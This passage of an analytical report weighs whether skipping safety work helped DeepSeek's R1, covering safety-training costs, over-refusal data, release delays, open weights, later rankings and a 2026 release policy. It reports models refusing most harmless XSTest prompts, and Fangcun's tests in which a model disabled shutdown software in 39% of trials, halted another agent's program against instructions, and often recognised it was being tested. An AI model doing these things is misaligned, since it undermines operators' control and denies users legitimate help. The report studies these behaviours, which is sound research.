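Safety training also seems to weaken some models' reasoning more than others'. Huang and colleagues trained another reasoning model, s1.1, on the same 1,000 reasoning examples from the SafeChain collection. Its science score fell by 7.1 points, compared with 1.0 point for the model distilled from R1. They suggest that the distilled model lost less because another R1 distillation wrote the examples, so the text resembled what the model being trained would have written anyway. The distilled model's harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, which they take as a sign that the trade-off remains.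 The *STAR-1* result is evidence against that interpretation, since the same distilled model became much safer with no average loss in reasoning.

The choice of tests also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues report that their model's average score rose from 69.65 to 70.32, but that average includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA score rose by 7.6 points, while the average of the other four tests, shown in the table, fell by 1.1 points. The results in *RealSafe-R1* therefore show a small safety tax, which the TruthfulQA gain hides in the overall average.

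Finally, some of the changes are noise. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, or eight more problems out of 30, after training on SafeChain's 40,000 examples. Learning to refuse harmful requests is very unlikely to have improved its mathematics that much.

#### Refusing harmless requests

The clearest cost of the extra training was that the models refused more harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues used 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a collection of questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a computer process. The share that each model answered in full fell sharply:

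| Size of distilled model (parameters) | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 78.4 | 18.4 |
| 7 billion | 90.0 | 9.6 |
| 8 billion | 90.8 | 56.8 |
| 14 billion | 94.0 | 74.8 |
| 32 billion | 94.0 | 79.2 |

*RealSafe-R1* calls this "a slight increase in refusals", which understates the change for a model that stopped answering nine out of ten safe questions. The larger models did much better, and few ordinary questions resemble those in XSTest. But a chatbot that refuses a fifth of the borderline questions would annoy some users.

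Wang and colleagues had the same problem and partly solved it by adding 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, along with helpful answers, to their training data. On average across two models, the share of XSTest's safe questions that the models did not refuse rose from 68.9% to 78.1%. The safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, and reasoning improved slightly. A developer can therefore adjust how cautious its model is, but it still has to trade off safety against refusing harmless requests.

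Jiang and colleagues made the distilled models safer without retraining them, by having them skip their chain of thought and answer at once. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, then gave safe answers to 99.7% of plain harmful requests, up from 55.3%, and to 98.8% of jailbreaks, up from 67.2%. Skipping the reasoning on every question would ruin a reasoning model, but DeepSeek's service could have skipped it only for questions that matched its keyword list. This safeguard would not have protected downloaded copies, because anyone who runs the model can turn the reasoning back on.

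#### Whether the results carry over to R1

The distilled models are much smaller than R1 and never went through its reinforcement learning for safety. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a distilled model was less safe than the model it started from in every test. It also suggested that R1's own safety training may have been insufficient. Jiang and colleagues found that the full R1 gave safe answers to 84.7% of plain harmful requests and 62.8% of jailbreaks, compared with 50.5% and 57.2% for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model. More safety training would therefore have had less room to improve R1 than the distilled model on plain requests, but almost as much on jailbreaks.

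Safety training would probably have weakened R1 less than it weakens smaller models. In *STAR-1*, the largest model was the only one whose reasoning improved after the training, and in *RealSafe-R1* the largest model still answered more of the harmless questions than the smaller ones did. But R1 has about 20 times as many parameters as the largest model in either study, so this is a long extrapolation.

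The most direct evidence comes from Huawei and Zhejiang University, which retrained R1 itself for safety and released the result as DeepSeek-R1-Safe in September 2025. They reported that its performance stayed within 1% of R1's. Both were reporting on their own product, which Huawei also used to promote its AI chips, so an independent test would be more convincing.

DeepSeek-V3.2's low failure rate in *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) also suggests that a model can be both safe and good at reasoning. But nobody has published scores for a version of V3.2 without safety training, so it is unclear how much, if at all, that training weakened the model.

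If R1 had scored one point lower on each of the ten tests, it would have led o1 on two tests instead of five, falling behind on both mathematics tests and in fixing software bugs. DeepSeek could still have said that R1 performed on par with o1, and hardly any users would have noticed the difference. A loss like the one from training on direct refusals would have been disastrous, but DeepSeek did not need to train R1 that way.

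### Time

Extra safety training would have taken days at most, so a long delay could only have come from testing and fixing any problems found. DeepSeek's final runs for R1-Zero and R1 took about 278 hours in total, or less than 12 days, so even two weeks of testing would have been a substantial delay by comparison.

The time OpenAI spent on safety work varied widely. It announced o3-mini on 20 December 2024, and outside safety researchers had finished with the model by 17 January, so their testing took four weeks at most. Extra safety tests on gpt-oss delayed that model by less than four weeks. But OpenAI said it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after the model finished training in 2022.

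A delay of two weeks would therefore have allowed a short round of tests, two months would have allowed more than o3-mini received, and six months would have matched GPT-4. Here is what each would have meant for a release planned for 20 January 2025:

| Delay | New release date | Rival reasoning models available by then |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 3 February 2025 | o3-mini |
| Two months | 20 March 2025 | o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Alibaba's QwQ-32B |
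| Six months | 20 July 2025 | All of these, plus OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 |

A two-week delay would have put R1's release three days after o3-mini's. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 87.3% on AIME at its highest setting, well above R1's 79.8%, so DeepSeek could no longer have claimed to match OpenAI's best available model in mathematics. R1 would also have been less surprising, because free ChatGPT users would already have had a reasoning model. But it would still have cost half as much as o3-mini, shown its full reasoning and had open weights. Those advantages mattered more to most users than a few points on a mathematics test, so DeepSeek would probably have kept most of its success.

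A two-month delay would have hurt R1 more than a shorter one. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and let users see its reasoning, which would have made R1's visible chain of thought less novel. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model released in March, needed far less memory than R1. Zhang and colleagues measured it at 62.1% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 53.0% for the R1 distillation of the same size, though it did worse on AIME. QwQ-32B would have competed mainly with DeepSeek's smaller models. R1 would still have been among the best open models, but its release would have looked like one of several that spring.

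After a six-month delay, the January version of R1 would have been out of date. OpenAI released o3 in April, as Alibaba did its open-weight Qwen3 models, and DeepSeek itself had a better R1 by May. DeepSeek is very unlikely to have published the old model unchanged in July, so the delay would have meant releasing a newer model into a more crowded market and missing the months in which R1 made the company famous.

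These comparisons probably overstate how much DeepSeek would have lost by waiting, since they hold rivals' release dates fixed. R1 came with a detailed account of its training, which other developers could use in their own models. If DeepSeek had published that account in March, some of the open models that followed might have arrived later or been weaker. OpenAI might also have given free users less access to o3-mini.

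DeepSeek could also have shortened the delay by starting tests earlier, on R1-Zero or a version between it and R1, as OpenAI did with a near-final version of o1. The final model would then have needed only a shorter check to see whether the last stage of training had changed anything important.

If every new model had to wait two months for tests, DeepSeek would always have been two months further behind, but the gap would not have grown with each release. OpenAI tested its models too, and the race depends on the difference between the two companies' delays. If DeepSeek had tested for as long as OpenAI did, it would have lost only the time it had gained by testing less. Nobody outside the company knows how long that was, because DeepSeek hasn't said when it finished R1 or what it did between then and the release on 20 January.

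### Staff

DeepSeek could have afforded more safety testers, but finding qualified people or moving them from other work may have been harder than paying them.

According to the contributor list in *DeepSeek-R1*, the 18 core authors worked on reinforcement learning, mathematics, code, general tasks, data labelling and the computer systems used for training. None of their role descriptions mentions safety. The four people who led the work on "other reasoning and general tasks" may have handled it, as may some of the many contributors whose roles the paper doesn't describe, but safety was evidently not a main job for any of the core authors.

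If DeepSeek had moved two of the 18 to safety for the whole project, the group would have had a ninth less time for everything else. That could have delayed R1 by some weeks or left it slightly worse at mathematics or code. The loss would have been smaller if DeepSeek had used less specialised staff, because safety training relies on the same methods as the rest of R1's training and the core team had already built the tools.

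The academic studies show roughly how many people the work needs. Eight researchers wrote *SafeChain*, which came out in February 2025, within weeks of R1. *STAR-1* also had eight authors and *RealSafe-R1* had six, and both appeared in April. All three teams started from public collections of harmful requests, without DeepSeek's inside knowledge of the model. Wang and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter model in only 45 minutes on eight modest graphics cards. A DeepSeek team of similar size could probably have done as much before the launch, at least for the distilled models.

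Dangerous-capability evaluations would have been harder to staff. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons requires biologists who know which steps are difficult, and DeepSeek may not have employed any. It could have sought outside help, as OpenAI did with o1, by asking METR or a Chinese institute to test R1 before release, although it might have hesitated to show an unreleased model to an American organisation.

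### Freedom to publish the weights

A more cautious DeepSeek might have withheld R1's weights. That could have hurt the company far more than setting aside computing and staff for safety work, because R1 reached American cloud companies, organisations with confidential data and everyone who built on the model through its published weights. Whether caution would have required withholding them depends on the rule DeepSeek adopted.

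Some developers had rules based on what a model can do. OpenAI's framework barred the release of any model rated high. For biological and chemical weapons, a high rating meant roughly that the model could help someone with only basic training make one. OpenAI rated o1 medium, and R1 was weaker than o1 in graduate-level science and research engineering, so R1 would probably not have been rated higher than medium.

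Anthropic's rules would probably not have required stricter safeguards for R1 either. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet under its ordinary safeguards and first applied stricter ones to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution against biological weapons. If the leading models of January 2025 had not crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, R1 is unlikely to have done so.

However, OpenAI's rating of o1 assumed working safeguards, which anyone who downloads a model can remove by retraining it. Huang and colleagues cite research that found reasoning models like R1 even more vulnerable to this than the models they were built from. The extra safety training described above would therefore have protected ordinary users but not stopped a determined attacker. A careful developer would have to ask what R1 could do with its safeguards removed.

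A developer could also treat the lack of tests as a reason to wait, since it can publish the weights a month later but can't take them back once they are out. That rule would have required DeepSeek to keep R1's weights private on 20 January, even if the model was harmless. Anthropic's policy would have been stricter still, because even its ordinary safeguards included protecting the weights from theft. A company that copied the whole policy could not have published its weights at all.

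OpenAI's later release of gpt-oss suggests that a developer can run a demanding safety test and still release open weights. Before the release, OpenAI retrained a copy of the model to be as good as possible at biological and cyber tasks, as a malicious user might. It concluded that even this version did not reach its threshold for high capability. Gpt-oss was more capable than the January 2025 version of R1, so R1 would quite possibly have passed a similar test. But OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to what other open models, which by then included R1, could already do. DeepSeek could not have relied on that argument as much in January, because no other open model reasoned as well as R1.

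A rule that required evidence of safety before release would probably have delayed the weights, while only a rule against all open releases would have kept them private for good. DeepSeek could have opened its app and paid service on 20 January, with the risk control system in place, and published the weights two months later if the tests found nothing alarming. The free app, low prices and visible reasoning would have been available from the start, but American cloud companies and people who wanted their own copies would have had to wait.

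If DeepSeek had never published the weights, it might have ended up more like Moonshot AI, which released a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 the same month. Moonshot also reported scores close to o1's, but it kept the weights private, and Kimi got far less attention abroad. Excessive caution doesn't explain this, because Kimi gave fewer safe answers than R1 when Jiang and colleagues tested both. Kimi responded safely to 76.4% of plain harmful requests and 46.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 84.7% and 62.8% for R1, and the researchers warn that filters on Moonshot's service may have made Kimi look safer than it was. The companies also differed in price and in how well developers knew them, so the weights can't explain the whole difference in attention. But the comparison suggests that DeepSeek had much more to lose by keeping R1 closed than by training it to refuse more.

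## How DeepSeek's position and safety practice changed after R1

If being less cautious gave DeepSeek a lasting advantage, the company should have kept its January 2025 position for as long as it stayed less cautious than its rivals. It had released several more models by the end of 2026, so we can check whether it kept that position.

### From R1-0528 to V4 Pro

DeepSeek kept pace with OpenAI for a few months. Artificial Analysis gave R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, a score of 68, compared with about 70 for OpenAI's o3, which had been released only six weeks earlier. R1 had been about two points behind o1 in January, so the gap had not grown.

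DeepSeek's next model, V3.1, came out in August 2025, and CAISI found it well behind the best American model in software engineering and cyber tasks. V3.2 followed in December. DeepSeek itself rated it slightly behind the top American developers' models, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes, Flash and Pro. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as R1. China Daily's *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026) reports that DeepSeek released an improved Pro on 12 August. It was the company's best model for only four weeks, until DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which has about a third as many parameters, in September. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) reproduces a post in which Artificial Analysis gave V4.1-Flash 40 points, more than Pro, at about a quarter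 of the price per token.

### DeepSeek's rank in late 2026

DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash to V4.1-Flash-1017 on 17 October. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* gives the new version 45 points, second among more than 120 large open-weight models. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had 58, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*.

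Artificial Analysis has replaced the tests in its index since 2025, so we can't compare this 13-point gap directly with the two-point gap of May 2025. Thirteen points is still a large gap on the new scale. DeepSeek's October update scored five points higher than its September version, and DeepSeek would need more than two more gains of that size to match Opus 5.5.

DeepSeek has also fallen in rankings based on human votes. R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, four days after its release. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives Arena's rankings for 23–29 November 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first overall. None of the Chinese models it lists is from DeepSeek. The highest was Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 22nd, and the others, at 26th and 27th, came from Alibaba and Moonshot.

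V4.1-Flash-1017 does appear in the separate ranking for front-end coding, in 22nd place with 1,659 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,822. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so voters should prefer Fable 5.2 with probability

*1 / (1 + 10^(−163/400)) ≈ 0.72*

Alibaba's Qwen4 Max was ninth with 1,752 points, which implies that voters would prefer it to DeepSeek's model about 63% of the time. DeepSeek had therefore fallen behind a Chinese competitor as well as the American companies.

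DeepSeek's own test results look better. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* reports that the October version scored 77 on DeepSWE, a software development test, against 74 for Claude Opus 5 and 73 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 11 tests for which DeepSeek published results, its model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ten, but Opus 5 came first on six, as Tamindir's *DeepSeek'in Yeni Modeli Bazı Testlerde Claude'u Geride Bıraktı* (2026) points out. Anthropic had released the stronger Opus 5.5 by then. DeepSeek had likewise compared R1 with o1 after OpenAI announced o3.

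How far DeepSeek trailed also depends on whether the models can use tools. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* compares V4.1-Flash with Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Without tools, V4.1-Flash scored 36.8 and Opus 5 scored 56.3. When they could search the web and run code, V4.1-Flash scored 63.9 and Opus 5 scored 63.6. The October update raised DeepSeek's score without tools to 42.6, still well below Opus 5's.

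R1 did well on exam questions and badly on tasks that required it to act on its own, whereas V4.1-Flash does best when it has tools. Factual accuracy remains a weakness. R1 was far behind o1 on short factual questions, and Tom's Hardware reports that V4.1-Flash-1017 often answers when it lacks the information to do so.

DeepSeek's rank may improve again. 凤凰网's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a user-submitted article, reported on 8 November that DeepSeek seemed to be testing a V4.1 Pro on some users. A developer who ran a private set of 50 tasks found that the service now completed 32, up from 24 for the August version of V4 Pro. But DeepSeek hadn't confirmed which model was answering, and 50 tasks are too few to measure the improvement reliably.

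### Usage grew while rank fell

DeepSeek's share of usage, by contrast, rose. In the second week of November 2026, V4.1-Flash processed 59.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, more than any other model, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*. That is slightly more than all of OpenRouter handled per week in July. A week later, DeepSeek's models processed 53.5% of the tokens handled by the ten most used models. In 2025, DeepSeek's share of all OpenRouter traffic had probably peaked at no more than a quarter.

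Part of this growth comes from how developers now use models. Franzen (2026) explains in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that a coding agent may reread the same files and instructions far more than it reads anything new. Each rereading adds to the token count, so the totals exaggerate how much more work people were getting done.

These agents also benefit most from DeepSeek's prices. DeepSeek charged $0.003 per million tokens of repeated input at off-peak times, a fiftieth of its price for new input. Its output cost $0.60 per million tokens off-peak and $1.20 at peak times, compared with $25 for Opus 5, which made it 21 to 42 times cheaper. R1 had been 27 times cheaper than o1-preview, so DeepSeek had kept its price advantage over closed models, though it had fallen behind them in the rankings.

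DeepSeek's price advantage over other open models was much smaller. Artificial Analysis puts the median price of output from large open models at $1.68 per million tokens, compared with DeepSeek's peak price of $1.20. It also measured V4.1-Flash-1017 at a notably fast 230 tokens per second. Developers could get a nearly top-ranked open model that was fast and slightly cheaper than most, which is enough to explain its popularity without reference to safety.

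Engineering was again a big reason for the low prices. V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters for each token, less than half as many as R1. Tom's Hardware reports that V4.1-Flash's KV cache, which stores what the model has computed about the text so far, needs a quarter as much fast chip memory as V4 Flash's did.

### Why DeepSeek lost its place near the top

In the race model, a developer's score is its capability minus its safety. DeepSeek showed no sign of becoming much more cautious before late 2026, so growing caution is unlikely to explain why it fell behind in 2025 and most of 2026. Either its capability grew more slowly than its rivals', or its rivals became less careful.

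The main explanation offered is a shortage of chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to use Huawei's chips for a model called R2 but had gone back to Nvidia's because of technical problems (recounted in Jackson, 2025, *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules*). The shortage was still a problem on 16 November 2026, when DeepSeek limited the length of free users' conversations and their daily usage to save computing power for paying customers. OhmyNews attributes the limits to a lack of chips and data centres.

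DeepSeek had by then raised about 150 billion yuan from outside investors, in June and October. The largest share would reportedly go to a data centre of its own. Money alone may not secure enough computing power, though. China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough for training, the consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

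Limited access to chips explains DeepSeek's gap with American companies better than its gap with other Chinese companies. Moonshot and Alibaba ranked above DeepSeek on Arena despite facing the same American export controls. But Triolo says they relied more on Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which they could use remotely, so they may have had more computing power for training. A new American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts that access. If Moonshot and Alibaba now slow down and DeepSeek doesn't, that would support the idea that overseas chips helped them get ahead.

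DeepSeek also gave away some of its lead by publishing R1's weights and training method, which other developers could build on. Releasing R1 without restrictions was one of the ways DeepSeek was less cautious, and it helped make the company famous and then helped its competitors catch up.

Caution did not keep other developers from ranking near the top either. American companies publish the results of their evaluations for severe risks, while Chinese companies do not, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (September 2025). Anthropic continued to do so in 2026 with its system card for Claude Fable 5, which ranked sixth overall on Arena that November. OpenAI and Anthropic also have outside organisations test their models.

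DeepSeek did little safety work and lost ground after R1 to developers that did more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if doing less safety work decided the race. This doesn't show that caution helped Anthropic or OpenAI, since both have far more computing power than DeepSeek. DeepSeek might also have fallen further behind if it had been more careful.

### Safety disclosures after R1

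In September 2025, the same month as the revised R1 paper, DeepSeek published a general account of how it trains its models. DeepSeek lists safety measures there, including safety assessments, red teaming (simulated attacks on its own models) and an internal system for managing risks, but gives no results for any of them. It also promises to release "all model weights" under the MIT licence, with no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous.

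The South China Morning Post reported later that month, citing only an unnamed person, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for "frontier risks" (severe risks from the most capable systems). Chang and Hsiao add in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that nobody outside the company knew what the evaluation covered or when it took place. If the report is right, DeepSeek was more careful than its publications suggest, but we can't tell whether it tested R1 this way before releasing it.

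DeepSeek released V3.2 that December without mentioning any pre-release safety tests. Transformer wrote that if DeepSeek had skipped them, it was "an extremely irresponsible decision", although it said V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. It also warned that American companies could use DeepSeek's example to justify doing less safety work. Sacks and Vance had used DeepSeek's success in a similar way at the start of the year.

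DeepSeek's grade in the AI Safety Index rose from an F in July 2025 to a D in December. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, produces the index by asking a panel of experts to grade AI companies. No company did better than a C+ in either edition.

Despite the disclosures, DeepSeek's models were vulnerable to misuse. In 2026, a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked on V4-Pro almost every time, so DeepSeek had apparently not fixed a known weakness.

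### Fangcun AI's tests

The most detailed outside evidence of improvement comes from Fangcun AI, the Beijing safety group that reported on V4.1-Flash-1017 in October 2026. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations, including five it designed itself. The Hong Kong financial news site etnet reports that Fangcun compared the model with the September version of V4.1-Flash and with the earlier V4 Flash and V4 Pro. Fangcun checked whether the models could tell they were being tested, broke rules when working alone, or would deceive or manipulate users.

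Outsiders' tests of R1 mostly measured whether the model would answer a harmful request. Fangcun instead tested the models as agents, which can cause harm through their actions during an ordinary task.

V4.1-Flash-1017 did better than the earlier V4 models in several of the tests. The Straits Times mentions tests in which a model has the chance to blackmail someone, can use dangerous tools, or has explicit instructions to allow a shutdown.

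When Fangcun only warned the model that a shutdown was coming, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, removing an obstacle to finishing its task. When Fangcun told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. An operator could therefore reduce the risk by adding that instruction, provided they thought of it in advance.

However, the model didn't always follow instructions. During a long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although Fangcun had told it not to interfere with it.

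Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. This makes the results an uncertain guide to its behaviour in normal use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so the true rates could be higher than 39% and 2%. It may also behave worse, if it treats the shutdown as part of a game with no real consequences.

Test recognition also makes the improvement over earlier models harder to interpret. If V4.1-Flash-1017 is better than its predecessors at recognising tests, that may explain some of its better behaviour.

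Fangcun took no money, free computing or private access from DeepSeek. It used DeepSeek's public API between 4 and 25 October, so it had at most nine days with the October version. Fangcun still has an interest in the outcome, because it develops safety products and gains if companies want outside evaluations. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times that the tests did not reveal problems "specific to DeepSeek" and that he wanted to draw attention to problems the whole industry shares. Global Times reported in the same article that the model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas of safety.

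### The December 2026 policy

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that DeepSeek had published a policy on what it calls systemic risks. The policy sets conditions for releasing future models, and the conditions get stricter as a model becomes more capable relative to other companies' models. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes three levels:

| Level | The model's capability | Conditions for release |
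|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may offer the service and publish the weights |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | An analysis of the red lines, strict measures to reduce risk, and explicit approval. Before publishing the weights, DeepSeek must also test the model without guardrails and consider a release in stages |
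| L3 | At or above the global frontier | An analysis of the red lines. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin |

The red lines are limits on risk that DeepSeek has set for itself. The safety margin is the distance between those limits and the risk that remains after its precautions.

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek assigns a separate level in each of four areas: cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model could be at L1 for chemical and biological risks and L3 for cyber attacks, whatever its overall rank.

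The main weakness of R1's release was that downloaded copies lacked DeepSeek's filter. The new policy addresses this by requiring DeepSeek to test models without guardrails, as others will run them. Neither article mentions DeepSeek testing what someone could do with a retrained model, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

#### How the relative levels work

Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on a set of cyber tests, the best closed model scores 70, and a new DeepSeek model scores 55. The new model is at L2. If another company then releases an open-weight model that scores 60, DeepSeek's unchanged model drops to L1 and needs no further analysis.

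This rule is reasonable in that an attacker who can already download the stronger model gains little from a weaker one. But the argument assumes that somebody checked the stronger model, or at least that it has done no great harm. If several companies adopted the rule, one careless release would lower the requirements for all the others. A fixed limit, such as the one in OpenAI's framework, would not change when a competitor published a model.

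In January 2025, no other open model reasoned as well as R1, while o1 was still slightly ahead overall. The rule would therefore probably have put R1 at L2 in any area where that kind of reasoning matters, and required DeepSeek to analyse the risks and test the bare model before publishing the weights. DeepSeek reported no such work at the time.

The rule might require less of DeepSeek's current models. V4.1-Flash-1017 ranks second among large open-weight models on a general index, so it could be at L1 in some or all of the four areas. Its strong results in software development suggest that it would be most likely to reach L2 in cyber attacks. The L3 conditions would apply only if DeepSeek caught up with the leading closed models in at least one area.

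#### What DeepSeek has promised and what it has done

The policy consists of promises about future releases. DeepSeek itself assigns each model a level, approves its release and judges whether the safety margin is large enough. IT之家 mentions an internal record of that judgement for L3, which outsiders might not see. OpenAI also graded its own models under its framework, but published the grades.

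DeepSeek has a mixed record with earlier promises. It released R1 with almost no safety documentation a month after promising more openness. It also did not join the Seoul commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, says these encouraged companies to set red lines and plan for models that cross them. DeepSeek's new policy, which came two and a half years after Seoul, does both.

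By then, DeepSeek had only published one long safety report, on R1, and made a model that behaved better than its predecessors in Fangcun's tests. The first real evidence about the policy will be whether DeepSeek publishes its tests when it releases a model at L2 or above. Withholding a model's weights would be stronger evidence, because DeepSeek would be giving up something of value.

### Success, regulation or capability

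DeepSeek became more careful after it succeeded. It published its first safety results eight months after R1 made it famous, and its release policy two months after the larger of its two rounds of outside funding. A well-known company has more to lose from an accident and can more easily pay for tests. If success made DeepSeek more careful, its low caution in January 2025 was partly a result of being small and little known, and we should not assume that low caution caused its success.

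Regulation is also a plausible cause. The Carnegie Endowment reports that R1 made China's leaders more confident and that they promised to create and improve AI laws. Chow notes in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that DeepSeek's account of its training came out while Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry. These two explanations are hard to separate because R1's success contributed to the government's new attitude.

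But Chinese oversight has largely been about content. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that China's internet regulator was checking models by asking them about politically sensitive subjects. Such checks would not give DeepSeek a reason to test an unfiltered model for biological risks. Chang and Hsiao suggest that Beijing's caution also leads companies to keep information about risks confidential. If so, regulation may have encouraged DeepSeek to run tests but discouraged it from publishing the results.

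European rules fit the content of the new policy better. The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the code of practice that helps companies comply names four such risks. DeepSeek's four are almost the same, but the European list also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek may have written its policy with European law in mind, or it may have borrowed a convenient list.

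DeepSeek attributes the change to greater capability. It says in the policy that models have improved rapidly and that research increasingly suggests the most advanced ones could have systemic consequences. Fangcun's results make this explanation believable, since R1 had no built-in way to use tools and so could hardly have disabled shutdown software. The policy's conditions also fit this explanation because they depend on what a model can do.

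The timing doesn't show which cause mattered most, because success, regulation and capability all increased before DeepSeek changed its approach. It is still some evidence against the idea that falling behind makes a developer less careful. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment chose Unsafe more often when they were behind, whereas DeepSeek adopted its strictest rules when it was further from the top than it had been in January 2025. But writing a policy is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and DeepSeek had not yet shown that it would accept a delay.
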